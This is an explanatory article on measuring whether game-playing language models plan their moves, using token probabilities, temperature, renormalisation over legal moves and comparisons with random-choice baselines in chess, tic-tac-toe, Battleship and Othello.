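# Inferring planning from output probabilities in game-playing language models

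## What does it mean to say that a language model planned a move?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a written chess or tic-tac-toe position and a request for a move, it will usually reply with one. The model works by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Anyone with access to these probabilities can compute how much probability the model gave to the move it made and how much it gave to the others. It is an open question whether these figures, compared with the number of moves available, can show that the model planned the move rather than guessing it or repeating a familiar pattern. No published study appears to have run the whole comparison on a language model, though researchers have worked on most of its parts.

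The question is also of interest outside games. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that long problems may require planning, and that planning mechanisms hidden inside a model could serve goals that nobody intended. "Planning" is an everyday word, so before anyone can look for it in a list of probabilities, it needs a definition precise enough that a test could show a model did not plan.

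### From probabilities to a move

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a family of openly downloadable models. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Separate software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. A chess move such as Nf3 can take several tokens, in which case its probability has to combine the probabilities of those tokens.

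The blogger Hornbeck, in *LLMs and Markov Chains*, calls the software that picks each token a "second system" and stresses its independence. The model can influence the pick only through its probabilities, and it has to continue from whatever token the software picks, even an unlikely one. *Text Generation*, a set of lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), gives greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, as the simplest way to pick. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

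Sampling comes with a setting called temperature, written T, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the model gives token i the probability p(i), the software draws it with probability

q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower temperatures shift weight towards the leading token, and as T approaches zero that token takes everything.

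An experiment in Hornbeck's post *Aside* (December 2025) shows how much the draw can affect the text. Hornbeck sent the smaller gpt-oss model a casual message about the board game Battleship and recorded the leading probabilities at every step. At one step the most likely token had 59% and the second most likely 12%. Three tokens later, the model gave "a" 29.5% and "some" 29.2%. At temperature zero the software picked "a". Hornbeck then raised the temperature in tiny steps while keeping the same seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. Somewhere between 0.0098022 and 0.0098084 the pick changed to "some", and the rest of the text changed as well.

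The formula explains why such a low temperature was enough. At T = 0.0098, it raises each probability to roughly the 102nd power, but the two tokens' original probabilities were so close that "some" is still drawn about 31% of the time. If the tokens had named two moves, someone who saw only the printed move would have mistaken a nearly even random choice for a preference.

### Sampling is not the opposite of planning

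A language model's move can be both planned and sampled, although people sometimes contrast the two. Sampling picks one move from a probability distribution, and any planning would have happened earlier, when the model computed that distribution.

A player can plan and still sample its move from a probability distribution. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing the board game four-in-a-row, describes such a player mathematically. The player computes a value V for each candidate move, following the possible replies if necessary, and then plays each move with a probability proportional to exp(V). It plays good moves often and bad ones occasionally, but lookahead shaped the probabilities of both.

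A player can also choose moves neither at random nor by planning, for example by always taking the first one on a list. In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) had two small language models play a newly invented strategy game at temperature zero, choosing from a numbered list of legal moves. Against an opponent that moved at random, one won 10% of its 50 games and the other won 2%. A locally run 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which also lost to random play, took the first move on the list in 66% of its decisions, compared with the 27% expected from a uniformly random choice. When Lucca shuffled the list before every decision, the model still took the first move 62% of the time, compared with an expected 22%.

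### Four accounts of a move

A more useful question is what produced the probabilities. Four answers cover most of the ground, and a single tic-tac-toe position is enough to tell them apart. X has taken two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and O is to move:

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

The legal moves are the six numbered squares. They also form the candidate set, the moves from which the model is assumed to choose, so the set's size, n, is 6.

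**Random choice** gives every move in the candidate set the same probability, 1/n, so each square gets 16.7%.

A model making a **pattern-based choice** favours moves that were common in similar contexts in its training text, without evaluating them. Here that could mean a corner, 3 or 7, because beginners' advice tends to recommend corners. But this position is also a well-known trap, and a model that had learned the standard warning would favour an edge square without calculating anything.

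**One-step evaluation** scores each move by features of the position immediately after it. A simple score is the number of lines with at least one O and no X, minus the number with at least one X and no O. If O takes corner 3, O has three such lines and X has two, so the score is +1. If O takes an edge, each side has three and the score is 0, so a corner move scores higher.

**Lookahead** scores a move by the replies and further moves that could follow. Suppose O takes 3, threatening to complete the diagonal at 7. X must block at 7, which creates threats at 4 and 8. O can block only one, so X wins. If O takes an edge instead, correct play on both sides leads to a draw. Lookahead therefore scores an edge above a corner, while the line count does the opposite.

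The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) divides this kind of reasoning into a search function, which generates the continuations, and a heuristic evaluation function, which scores the positions where the search stops. Chen and colleagues combine the two with the minimax rule, under which the player chooses the move with the highest value and assumes that the opponent will choose the one with the lowest. One-step evaluation, which they call "myopic", applies the same evaluation function to the position right after the player's own move, without searching further.

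Their exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. For the lookahead player, let a draw count 0 and a loss −1.

| Account | Each corner (3, 7) | Each edge (2, 4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Pattern-based choice | depends on the training text | depends on the training text |
| One-step evaluation | 28.8% | 10.6% |
| Lookahead | 7.8% | 21.1% |

The lookahead player in the table still chooses one of the two losing corners about 16% of the time. Multiplying all the scores by five, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by five, reduces that to 0.3%. With the same scaling, the one-step player chooses a losing corner 98.7% of the time. It gives each of those corners 49%, while the lookahead player gives no move more than 25% because it divides its probability among four equally good moves. A short-sighted player can therefore be more confident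 in a single move than a player that plans.

Strength of play is also an unreliable guide to whether a player planned, because a program that follows fixed rules can beat one that calculates a single move ahead. Lucca also played hand-written programs against one another. One chose moves at random, and another followed a fixed list of priorities (capture if possible, then make any winning attack, and so on), which is about as close as a short program comes to pattern-based choice. A one-step player tried every legal move and kept the one with the best immediate score. Lucca labels this program "lookahead", although it considers nothing beyond its own move. It beat the random program in 97% of games but lost to the priority list, 30% to 69%. A program that searched beyond its own move beat all the others at least 89% of the time.

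Ruling out random choice also does little to show that a model planned a move. For *A Little Analysis Goes* (2025), Hornbeck played Battleship against ChatGPT on a grid of 56 squares and counted how often it fired at a square it had already tried. Simulated random fire produced about twelve repeats in 42 shots, and ChatGPT produced fewer. Hornbeck still could not say whether it had a strategy or was replaying fragments of games from its training text. The comparison also depends on which squares the random player can choose. The simulated player could fire at any square on the grid. A player choosing at random among the untried squares would never have repeated a shot, so by that standard ChatGPT did worse than chance.

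### What would have to change

Planning here means choosing a move because of lookahead. This definition is counterfactual, since it implies that the player would have chosen differently if the current position had been the same but the later consequences had been different.

In the tic-tac-toe position, such a test could add a rule that the game ends in a draw once six marks are on the board. The current board, the six legal moves and the line counts after each move stay the same. But X needed a seventh mark to win, so the corner moves no longer lose, and all six moves now lead to a draw. The one-step player's probabilities stay at 28.8% and 10.6%, while the lookahead player now gives each move 16.7%.

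Random choice would produce exactly the same numbers, so someone who saw only the second version of the game could not tell the planner from the guesser. The evidence for planning is the change in the numbers between the two versions. A pattern-based player's numbers might also change, simply because its prompt contains an unfamiliar rule, so it matters that the change is in the direction that planning around the new consequences would produce.

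Planning in this sense comes in degrees. In one formula from Chen and colleagues' study, a move's value is (1 − γ) times its immediate score plus γ times the value calculated from the positions that follow. This amounts to one-step evaluation at γ = 0 and full lookahead at γ = 1. A player with γ between 0 and 1 gives later consequences some weight, but less than they deserve.

Much of the research on planning in language models uses the word in a slightly different sense. Nainani and colleagues mean that a model chooses a later word in advance and writes the preceding words to lead to it, as a poet might choose a rhyme before starting the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a small example, in which a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" before it. The standard of proof is causal here too, since both studies require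 that something inside the model cause the later word and also shape the words leading to it. But these studies concern words the model will write, whereas the consequences of a move unfold in a game where the opponent chooses half the moves, and the model may never write any of them down. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning explicit when the plan appears in the output and implicit when it exists only in the model's internal activity. By this definition, if a model that outputs only a move has planned it, the planning was implicit.

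### Why games

The rules of a game determine exactly which moves are legal, and therefore n, the number of alternatives. Almost no other kind of text allows such a count; nobody can list every sensible next sentence of a letter, for example. For small games, a computer can also grade every move. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, generated every legal tic-tac-toe position with its legal moves and its best moves under minimax, and used this data to train and test small language models. In larger games such as chess, strong engines can grade moves, but with less certainty.

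If we know both the legal moves and the best ones, we can calculate exactly how often random play would choose a best move, and comparing a model with that baseline can reverse a conclusion. Nagar and Tan's best model showed more skill relative to chance in positions with five or more legal moves than in those with at most two, even though it chose a best move less often (63.6% against 83.1%). Random play would have scored 39.2% and 76.0%, respectively. The model's improvement over chance was therefore 40.2% of the maximum possible improvement in the positions with many moves and 29.7% in those with few.

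Games also let an experimenter separate knowledge of the rules from the choice of a move. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a puzzle experiment that gave models a list of the valid moves at every step. None of the models solved any of the puzzles, and most often they kept returning to positions they had already visited. Newer models may well do better, but the experiment shows that a model can know which moves are allowed and still have no route to the goal.

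The main weakness of games as evidence of planning is that a model may already be familiar with them. Chess is so common online that a model's strong chess move may come from memory. Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row partly because it is less likely to be over-represented online. Lucca wrote a game from scratch so that no model could have seen its positions before. This rules out remembered positions as an explanation for good moves, but the small language models in Lucca's experiments made few good moves, and Lucca did not test a frontier model.

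## How is the probability of a move measured?

A language model gives probabilities to tokens, but a move is often longer than one token. To measure how strongly a model favoured a move, an experimenter has to write out every legal move, compute the probability that the model would produce each move exactly as written, and compare the results. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) applies most of this procedure to chess endgames and is a useful template.

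Parfenova took 200 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a known solution, and used a two-line prompt. The first line gave the position in FEN, a standard code that describes a chessboard in one line of text. The second was "Best move in UCI:". UCI notation gives a move's starting square and then its destination, so moving a pawn from e2 to e4 is written e2e4. Parfenova added up the logarithms of the probabilities of each candidate move's tokens and ranked the candidates by their totals.

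On the full set of puzzles, the candidates were the solution, the move that a model had produced earlier, the choice of the chess engine Stockfish, and some other legal moves. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored every legal move on 50 of the puzzles. It ranked the solution first in 24.5% of the full set with the selected candidates, and in 16% to 18% of the 50 puzzles with all legal moves. The 50 puzzles may have been harder than the rest, but a solution is also more likely to rank first when there are fewer candidates.

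Parfenova needed only ranks to test whether written explanations shift a model's preferences. To compare probabilities with the number of available moves, the experimenter also has to record how much probability falls outside the legal moves, then rescale the rest so that it adds up to one.

### A worked example

Suppose White has a king on h1 and a pawn on e2, Black has only a king on h3, and White is to move. In FEN this is 8/8/8/8/8/7k/4P3/7K w - - 0 1. Black's king guards g2 and h2, which leaves three legal moves: e2e4, e2e3 and h1g1. Suppose also that the model's vocabulary splits each move into two tokens, one per square. The probability of the whole move is then the probability of the first token times the probability of the second token given the first. With invented numbers:

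| Text | First token | Second token, given the first | Move probability | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2e4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.609 |
| e2e3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.174 |
| h1g1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.217 |
| Anything else | | | 0.31 | |

For a move m made of tokens t₁ to t_K, after a prompt x, the general formula is

P(m | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(t_K | x, t₁, …, t_K₋₁).

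Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because long products become too small to store accurately. For e2e4 the sum is −0.511 − 0.357 = −0.868, and its exponential is again 0.42. The last column shows each move's probability divided by 0.69, the total for the legal moves.

The first token alone would have been misleading. The model gives e2 a probability of 60% and h1 only 25%, but it gives the king move from h1 a higher probability than e2e3.

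A move's probability is also harder to measure when its text is the beginning of another move's. In chess notation, O-O is castling on the king's side and O-O-O is castling on the queen's side, so the probability of O-O has to include the probability that the text stops there. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had the same problem in two games where models chose a number from 0 to 30. They counted a "2" as the answer 2 only if the next token ended the reply, because otherwise the probability of 2 would have included the probability of 20.

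### The share that falls outside the legal moves

The remaining 31% in the example covers illegal moves, such as h1h2, and text that is not a move. Renormalising discards this share, so it needs to be recorded separately. A model that puts 69% of its probability on legal moves and one that puts 0.69% on them could have identical renormalised probabilities.

Such low shares are a practical concern. When Parfenova had models write a move together with an explanation, 51% of GPT-4.1-mini's outputs contained a legal move, compared with about 4% for a small Llama model. Today's strongest models would probably do better. But the scoring prompt itself also seems to have left the legal moves with little probability. On 20 puzzles, the log-probability of the solution averaged −17.64 for Qwen2.5-32B, equivalent to about 2 in 100 million. The solution was often not the top-ranked move, but on the larger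 set the top-ranked move was only about eight times as likely on average. The model may have put most of its probability on a space, or some other text, before the move. The moves can still be ranked under those conditions, but they are replies that the model would almost never give.

Montero-Porras and colleagues dealt with this by adding up the probability of all the valid answers they could see. If the total was below 0.90, as it would be in the chess example, they left the case out of any analysis that needed the whole distribution.

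Renormalised probabilities are the frequencies that would result if software discarded every reply that was not a legal move and asked again from the start. Blocking illegal tokens at each step gives different numbers. In the example, software might allow only e2 or h1 as the first token, and then only squares that complete a legal move. The king move then rises from 21.7% to 29.4%, because g1 receives all the probability that the model had put on illegal squares after h1, and e2e4 falls from 60.9% to 54.9%. Experimenters who use an interface that enforces legal output need to know which method it follows.

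### The move played, the top move and the average

"The probability of the model's move" can refer to three different quantities. The top move in the example, e2e4, has a renormalised probability of 60.9%. The move played has the same probability if the software draws e2e4, but only 21.7% if it happens to draw h1g1. Over many draws, the probability of the move played averages

Σ p(i)² = 0.609² + 0.174² + 0.217² = 0.448.

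This sum of squares is also the chance that two independent draws produce the same move. It never exceeds the probability of the top move, and equals it only when all moves with nonzero probability are equally likely. If those moves make up the whole candidate set of n moves, both values are 1/n.

Two experimenters could therefore study the same model in the same position and report 61% and 45%, because one recorded the probability of the top move and the other averaged over sampled moves. Greedy decoding does not always remove the difference, since it takes the most probable token at each step and can miss the most probable move. Suppose the model gives e2 a 50% probability as the first token, split evenly between the moves e2e4 and e2e3, and gives h1 40%, followed by g1 90% of the time. Greedy decoding would start with e2 and play a move with a probability of 25%, although h1g1 has a probability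 of 36%.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) measures how predictable models are at rock-paper-scissors by the probability of their top move. This measure, called "determinism", ranges from one third to one. West and Potts compared a base Llama model, which had only learned to continue text, with versions trained further as assistants. The base model's determinism was usually near 0.5, while the large assistant version's came close to 1 in some rounds. Each model played against a program that could see its probabilities and countered its most likely move. The large assistant version lost 67% of those rounds and the base model lost 49%. Additional training was therefore enough to produce a high probability for the top move, even though this was a weakness in the game.

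### Spelling and length

Models can write the same move in several ways. Part of the missing 31% in the chess example could belong to Kg1, which is h1g1 in another notation, or to h1g1 with a space in front. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described the general problem, in which "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single answer. The usual remedy is to add up the probabilities of the different forms. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does this for forms that differ in capitalization or leading spaces, and West and Potts did it for the tokens that could stand for "rock", "paper" or "scissors".

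No list of spellings is complete, but a simple check shows when the omissions could change the top choice. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), they cannot do so if the total probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers. The chess example fails this check because the gap is 0.42 − 0.15 = 0.27, while 0.31 lies outside the list. If all of that 0.31 belonged to other spellings of the king move, the move's total would be 0.46 and it would become the top choice. Even when the check is passed, the probabilities themselves could still be wrong.

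Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, which reweights each answer by how likely it is in that kind of task before the model sees the particular question. For chess, this would mean dividing a move's probability by its probability when the prompt contains no position. This would help find moves the model favors regardless of position, such as e2e4. But the corrected score no longer measures how often the model would play the move, so it cannot replace the move probability.

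Adding the log-probabilities of a move's tokens is the right choice here because the sum gives the log of the text's actual probability. Some researchers average them instead, to compensate for longer moves multiplying more probabilities together. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compares both methods on verbs and finds that averaging overcorrects: after early training, two-token singular verbs always scored higher than one-token plurals. The same would happen with moves. In the example, e2e4 has a probability of 0.42 but an average of about 0.65 per token, so averaging would place it above a one-token move with a probability of 0.50.

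### First words and option labels

Many tests of language models avoid multiplying token probabilities by offering answers labelled A, B, C and D and reading off the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared these letters with the answers the models then wrote. On survey questions, the two differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13% for the largest. Some replies began with "Sure", and others were refusals. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers were more stable than the letters when the question's form changed, although the two were about equally stable for the one model whose letters matched its written answers.

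These were early chat models, but a first token can still have little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examines how Gemma 4 31B begins its solutions to school mathematics problems. In the version trained to follow instructions, the most likely first token had an average probability of 99.5%. When forced to start with other tokens, down to the twentieth most likely, the model solved almost as many problems.

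One solution is to write the beginning of the reply for the model. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, inserted a short phrase such as "The correct option is:" so that the next token had to be the answer. Gemma-2-9B's score on a broad knowledge test rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, though some other models gained only a point or two. Parfenova's "Best move in UCI:" serves a similar purpose but is part of the prompt, not the reply. The method is limited for studying planning because it measures the move a model makes immediately, which may differ from the move it would make after writing out its reasoning.

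Labels also introduce bias. Wang and colleagues found that when the prompt contained a sample answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model's first token favoured C on about 85% of questions, compared with 32% under a plain instruction. In games, the labels are usually the numbers of a move list. One agent in *GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024), for example, picks an action by its number, and the probability of the next token feeds into the agent's evaluation of that action. This probability combines the model's preference for the move with its preferences for the number and for the place in the list. The last two preferences can be strong, as with Lucca's Llama player, which took the first move on the list in most of its decisions.

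Wang and colleagues shuffled the options ten times per question and averaged the results. Researchers can do the same with a list of moves. Scoring the text of the moves avoids labels, but without the list in the prompt, the model may put more probability on illegal moves.

### The wording of the prompt

Even with clean scoring, rewording a prompt can change the results, though the evidence on how much is mixed. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve versions of each prompt. When they scored answer options by probability, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. They concluded that most of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring.

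Montero-Porras and colleagues found large effects that are harder to attribute to scoring. They suggested a number to the models before each choice and varied only the sentence that presented the suggestion. A model could put most of its probability on the suggested number under one wording and almost none under another, even though they had excluded cases in which too much of the probability was unobserved. Hua and colleagues asked questions with correct answers, on which a confident model's probabilities can't change much. A choice among several reasonable moves is probably more like the number games than like those questions.

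A single prompt is not enough to measure the probability of a move, so an experimenter can repeat the measurement with several wordings and report the range. If the range is wider than the differences in probability between positions, the probabilities depend more on the prompt than on the game.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download, can read every token probability. Commercial interfaces often return only the few most likely tokens. Such a list still limits the other probabilities, because if the fifth and last token listed has 2%, no unlisted token can have more. A single reply gives second-token probabilities only for the first token that the software drew. If it drew e2, the reply does not include the probabilities of tokens that could follow h1.

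Where the interface returns too little, or nothing, the experimenter can ask for a move many times and count. Each request must use the same prompt and start a new conversation, and the temperature must be 1 if the counts are to estimate the model's own probabilities. Suppose 145 requests about the chess position yield 100 legal moves: 61 times e2e4, 22 times h1g1 and 17 times e2e3. The estimate for e2e4 is 61%. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

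[ p̂ + z²/2N ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N² ) ] / (1 + z²/N),

where p̂ = 0.61, N = 100 and z = 1.96. It gives 51% to 70%. Narrowing that to about five points either side would take some 370 legal moves, or roughly 530 requests for a single position.

Estimates from sampling are worse for rare moves. If a move never appears among 100 sampled legal moves, its probability is probably below 3%, but it could be 2% or one in a million.

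Small samples also exaggerate how concentrated the choice is. Suppose a model chooses evenly among 30 moves, so that each has a probability of 3.3%. In ten draws, the most frequent move will make up at least 10% of the total, and the sum of the squared frequencies will average 13%, though the true value of both is 3.3%. With two equally likely moves, the sum of squares will average 55% instead of 50%. Because the error depends on the number of moves, it could distort the relationship that the experimenter wants to study. An exact remedy for the sum of squares is to count the share of pairs of draws in which both are the same move. The 61, 22 and 17 moves above form 4,950 pairs, of which 2,197 match, giving 44.4%.

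Counting a model's moves over repeated requests should give similar results to reading its token probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) treats token probabilities as a good approximation to the frequencies of answers over many identical requests. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared the two methods directly and only partly supports this. It measured how strongly models believed that various things were real, once from token probabilities and once from repeated answers that another model classified. The two measures had a correlation of 0.974 across 72 combinations of model and condition, but the gaps between conditions were wider with repeated answers, in one model by 9 to 30 percentage points. The high correlation makes either method suitable for comparing positions, but an experimenter should not mix the two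 in one data set.

### Which models still show their probabilities

A September 2026 copy of OpenAI's programming reference still lists token log-probabilities among the data that developers can request, but whether a request succeeds depends on the model and the settings. Montero-Porras and colleagues obtained the five most likely tokens from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off. Users on OpenAI's developer forum report less consistent results. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, the older GPT-4.1-nano accepted a user's request for 20 tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a similar request worked on GPT-5.4 but had problems on GPT-5.4-mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user received an empty list whenever the interface enforced a fixed output format, which is the setting that would restrict a game-playing model to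 legal moves.

The newest models are harder to measure. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and no way to turn reasoning off. EvoLink, a company that resells access to the model, says Astra also no longer has temperature or log-probability settings, but this is the reseller's account, not OpenAI's. OpenAI offers a "none" setting for reasoning on the related model GPT-6.1 Terra but not on GPT-6.1 Sol.

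For a model that always reasons first, repeated play estimates a move's average probability across the different lines of reasoning the model may write. This differs from the probabilities in the chess example because each line of reasoning can change the probability of the final move. A move that appears in 61% of replies could have had a probability of 61% every time, or it could have been almost certain after some lines of reasoning and almost impossible after others.

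## What do the probabilities look like when moves are picked at random?

When a move is picked at random from a candidate set of n moves, each move has a probability of 1/n. A chess game starts with 20 legal moves, so each would get 5%. In a position with 40 legal moves, each would get 2.5%. If a model gives a move 10%, that is twice the random probability in the first position and four times the random probability in the second.

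When a player picks at random among n moves, each move has probability 1/n, and the log of that probability is −log n. Plotted against log n, this is a straight line with a slope of −1, and each doubling of n lowers the log-probability by log 2, about 0.693. Even a player with no preferences gives each move less probability as the number of moves grows, so anyone looking for a correlation across positions has to use that line as the baseline.

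Entropy describes how evenly a player spreads its probability over the whole candidate set:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i).

The entropy of the move probabilities is zero when one move has all the probability. When moves are picked uniformly at random, each of the n moves contributes (log n)/n to the entropy, so the total is log n, the highest entropy possible with n moves.

Temperature makes no difference to a random player, because raising equal probabilities to the same power leaves them equal. At a temperature of zero, however, the software has to break the tie. If it always takes the first move on the list, a model that gives every move the same probability will play the same move every time, and someone who counted its moves would wrongly conclude that it gave that move a probability of 1.

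### Measuring the distance from random choice

The earlier chess example had three legal moves, with invented probabilities of 60.9% for e2e4, 21.7% for h1g1 and 17.4% for e2e3. Picking a move at random would give each one a probability of 33.3%.

The simplest comparison is to multiply a move's probability by n. For e2e4, 0.609 × 3 = 1.83, so the move is 1.83 times as likely as it would be if picked at random. However, the maximum score depends on n. A move with 100% probability scores 3 here but would score 30 in a position with thirty moves.

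Dividing the entropy by log n gives a ratio that runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for random choice. The entropy in the example is 0.302 + 0.332 + 0.304 = 0.938, and log 3 is 1.099, so the ratio is 0.85. When there is only one legal move, log n is zero and the ratio is undefined, so forced moves have to be left out.

The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of moves, which is how many moves a player would have to pick from uniformly at random to give the same entropy. For the model here, it is e^0.938, or about 2.56.

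Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions, P and Q, over the same moves. The first step is to average them into a third distribution, M. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p(i) log₂(p(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σ q(i) log₂(q(i)/m(i)).

The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no move in common. In the example, averaging the model with the random player gives 47.1%, 27.5% and 25.4%, and the divergence is 0.057. The random player gives some probability to every move, so a model's divergence from it never reaches 1. A model that puts all its probability on one move has a divergence of 0.459 when there are three possible moves and 0.894 when there are thirty.

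| Measure, for n = 3 | Random choice | Chess example | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-move probability × n | 1 | 1.83 | 3 |
| Entropy / log n | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Effective number of moves | 3 | 2.56 | 1 |
| Divergence from random choice | 0 | 0.057 | 0.459 |

These four figures don't depend on which moves get which probabilities, so they would stay the same if the best and worst moves swapped probabilities. They can show that a model gives some moves more probability than others, but checking whether those moves are good requires a comparison with a chess engine or a solved game.

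### Random over which moves?

Every measure in the table depends on n, and therefore on the candidate set, as in Hornbeck's Battleship comparison. The aim of that game is to find hidden ships by firing at squares on a grid. Suppose that one ship, three squares long, lies horizontally or vertically somewhere on this board, and that the player has missed five times (marked o):

```
    A B C D E
 1  . . o . .
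 2  . . . . .
 3  o . o . o
 4  . . . . .
 5  . . o . .
```

If the rules allow a second shot at the same square, all 25 squares are legal, and a random shot would hit the ship 12% of the time. Choosing only among the 20 untried squares would raise this to 15%. The ship no longer fits in any of the corners, so only 16 squares could hold part of it, and a random shot at one of those would hit 18.75% of the time.

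Suppose that a model gives each of the 16 possible squares a probability of 6.25%. With n = 16, this is random choice. With n = 25, each of those squares is 1.56 times as likely as chance and the entropy is 86% of its maximum, so the same probabilities show a preference. Both descriptions are correct, because the model spreads its probability evenly over the squares that could hold the ship and avoids the others. This requires keeping track of earlier shots and working out where the ship fits, but it doesn't require considering any later shot.

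The rules do not always settle which set of moves to use. In the text version of Battleship in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), the game reports a hit if the square holds a ship and the agent has not fired at it before. The second condition would be pointless if the rules excluded repeated shots. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) uses random fire as a baseline for language models that can also ask questions about the hidden ships. Llama 4 Scout, one of the weaker models, had a win rate of 68.8% against this baseline. A random player that wastes shots on squares it has already fired at would be easier for any model to beat than one that fires only where a ship could be.

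Besides ruling squares out, a player can work out how likely each remaining square is to contain a ship. An algorithm in *Constrained Optimal Querying* (2022) does this by listing every arrangement of ships that is still possible. On the board above, the ship has 12 possible positions. Four of them cover B2, which therefore has a 33% chance of a hit, while A2 has only 8%. The algorithm prefers the square whose chance is closest to 50%. In tests, its shots formed diagonal lines three squares apart. The researchers had not designed this pattern, which appeared because each miss lowers the chance of a hit on the neighbouring squares. The algorithm looks only one step ahead, but an observer could easily take the pattern for planning.

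The narrowest candidate set is not always the fairest, as the word game Wordle shows. The player has to find a hidden five-letter word, and each guess earns clues about its letters. As Cunanan and Thielscher (2023) explain in *On Optimal Strategies for Wordle and General Guessing Games*, the original game accepted 12,972 words as guesses but had only 2,315 possible answers. A good player will sometimes guess a word that cannot be the answer, because it will give more useful clues.

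Cunanan and Thielscher tested 325 ways of choosing the next guess. The worst was to take the alphabetically first word that could still be the answer, which needed 4.35 guesses on average. The best needed 3.43 and gave first priority to guesses with many different possible replies. A candidate set limited to possible answers would have excluded some of the best guesses. It is safer to use all legal moves as the main candidate set and report narrower sets alongside it.

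### Networks that learned to play at random

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of Othello, so its output should also be random. In the game, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The training data listed each game as a sequence of squares, with one token per move, so a token's probability is the move's probability.

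Training pushes a language model to match the frequencies in its training text. If the program that generated the games picked uniformly at random from the legal moves, the ideal output gives each of the n legal moves in a position a probability of 1/n. The first player has four legal opening moves, so each should get 25%.

Othello has far too many possible games to list, so Li and colleagues' program presumably drew a random legal move at each turn. Their description leaves some doubt, though, because they write that they sampled uniformly from the "leaves" of the game tree, that is, from all the complete games. Taken literally, this would make a move that leads to three complete games three times as likely as a move that leads to one.

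On games it had not seen, Othello-GPT's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for a version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. This shows that the model learned which moves are legal, but not that it gave them equal probabilities, since a model that gave one legal move 90% could have the same error rate.

To produce perfect 1/n output, the network would still have to work out which moves are legal from the list of squares played, and in Othello that depends on which discs every earlier move flipped. You couldn't tell from such output whether the network chooses at random or follows patterns in its training games, because Othello-GPT reproduces the move frequencies of those games, and their legal moves happen to be equally frequent. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the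 four opening moves. Its ideal output for the first move is one third for each of the other three moves and zero for C5, although the rules are the same.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained some of their chess models to give equal probability to every valid next token, instead of training them to predict the next token in a game. The models write moves in UCI notation, so the training target gives equal probability to every square with a piece that can move, and then to every square that the chosen piece can reach.

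This makes the options for each token equally likely, but not the moves. In the chess position with three legal moves, the pawn has two of them and the king has one. A model that met its target exactly would give the pawn and the king 50% each, so e2e4 and e2e3 would get 25% each and h1g1 would get 50%. The king move would be 1.5 times as likely as it would be if all three moves were equally likely, and someone who did not know about the training might wonder why. At the start of a game, all moves would be equally likely, because ten pieces can move and each has exactly two moves.

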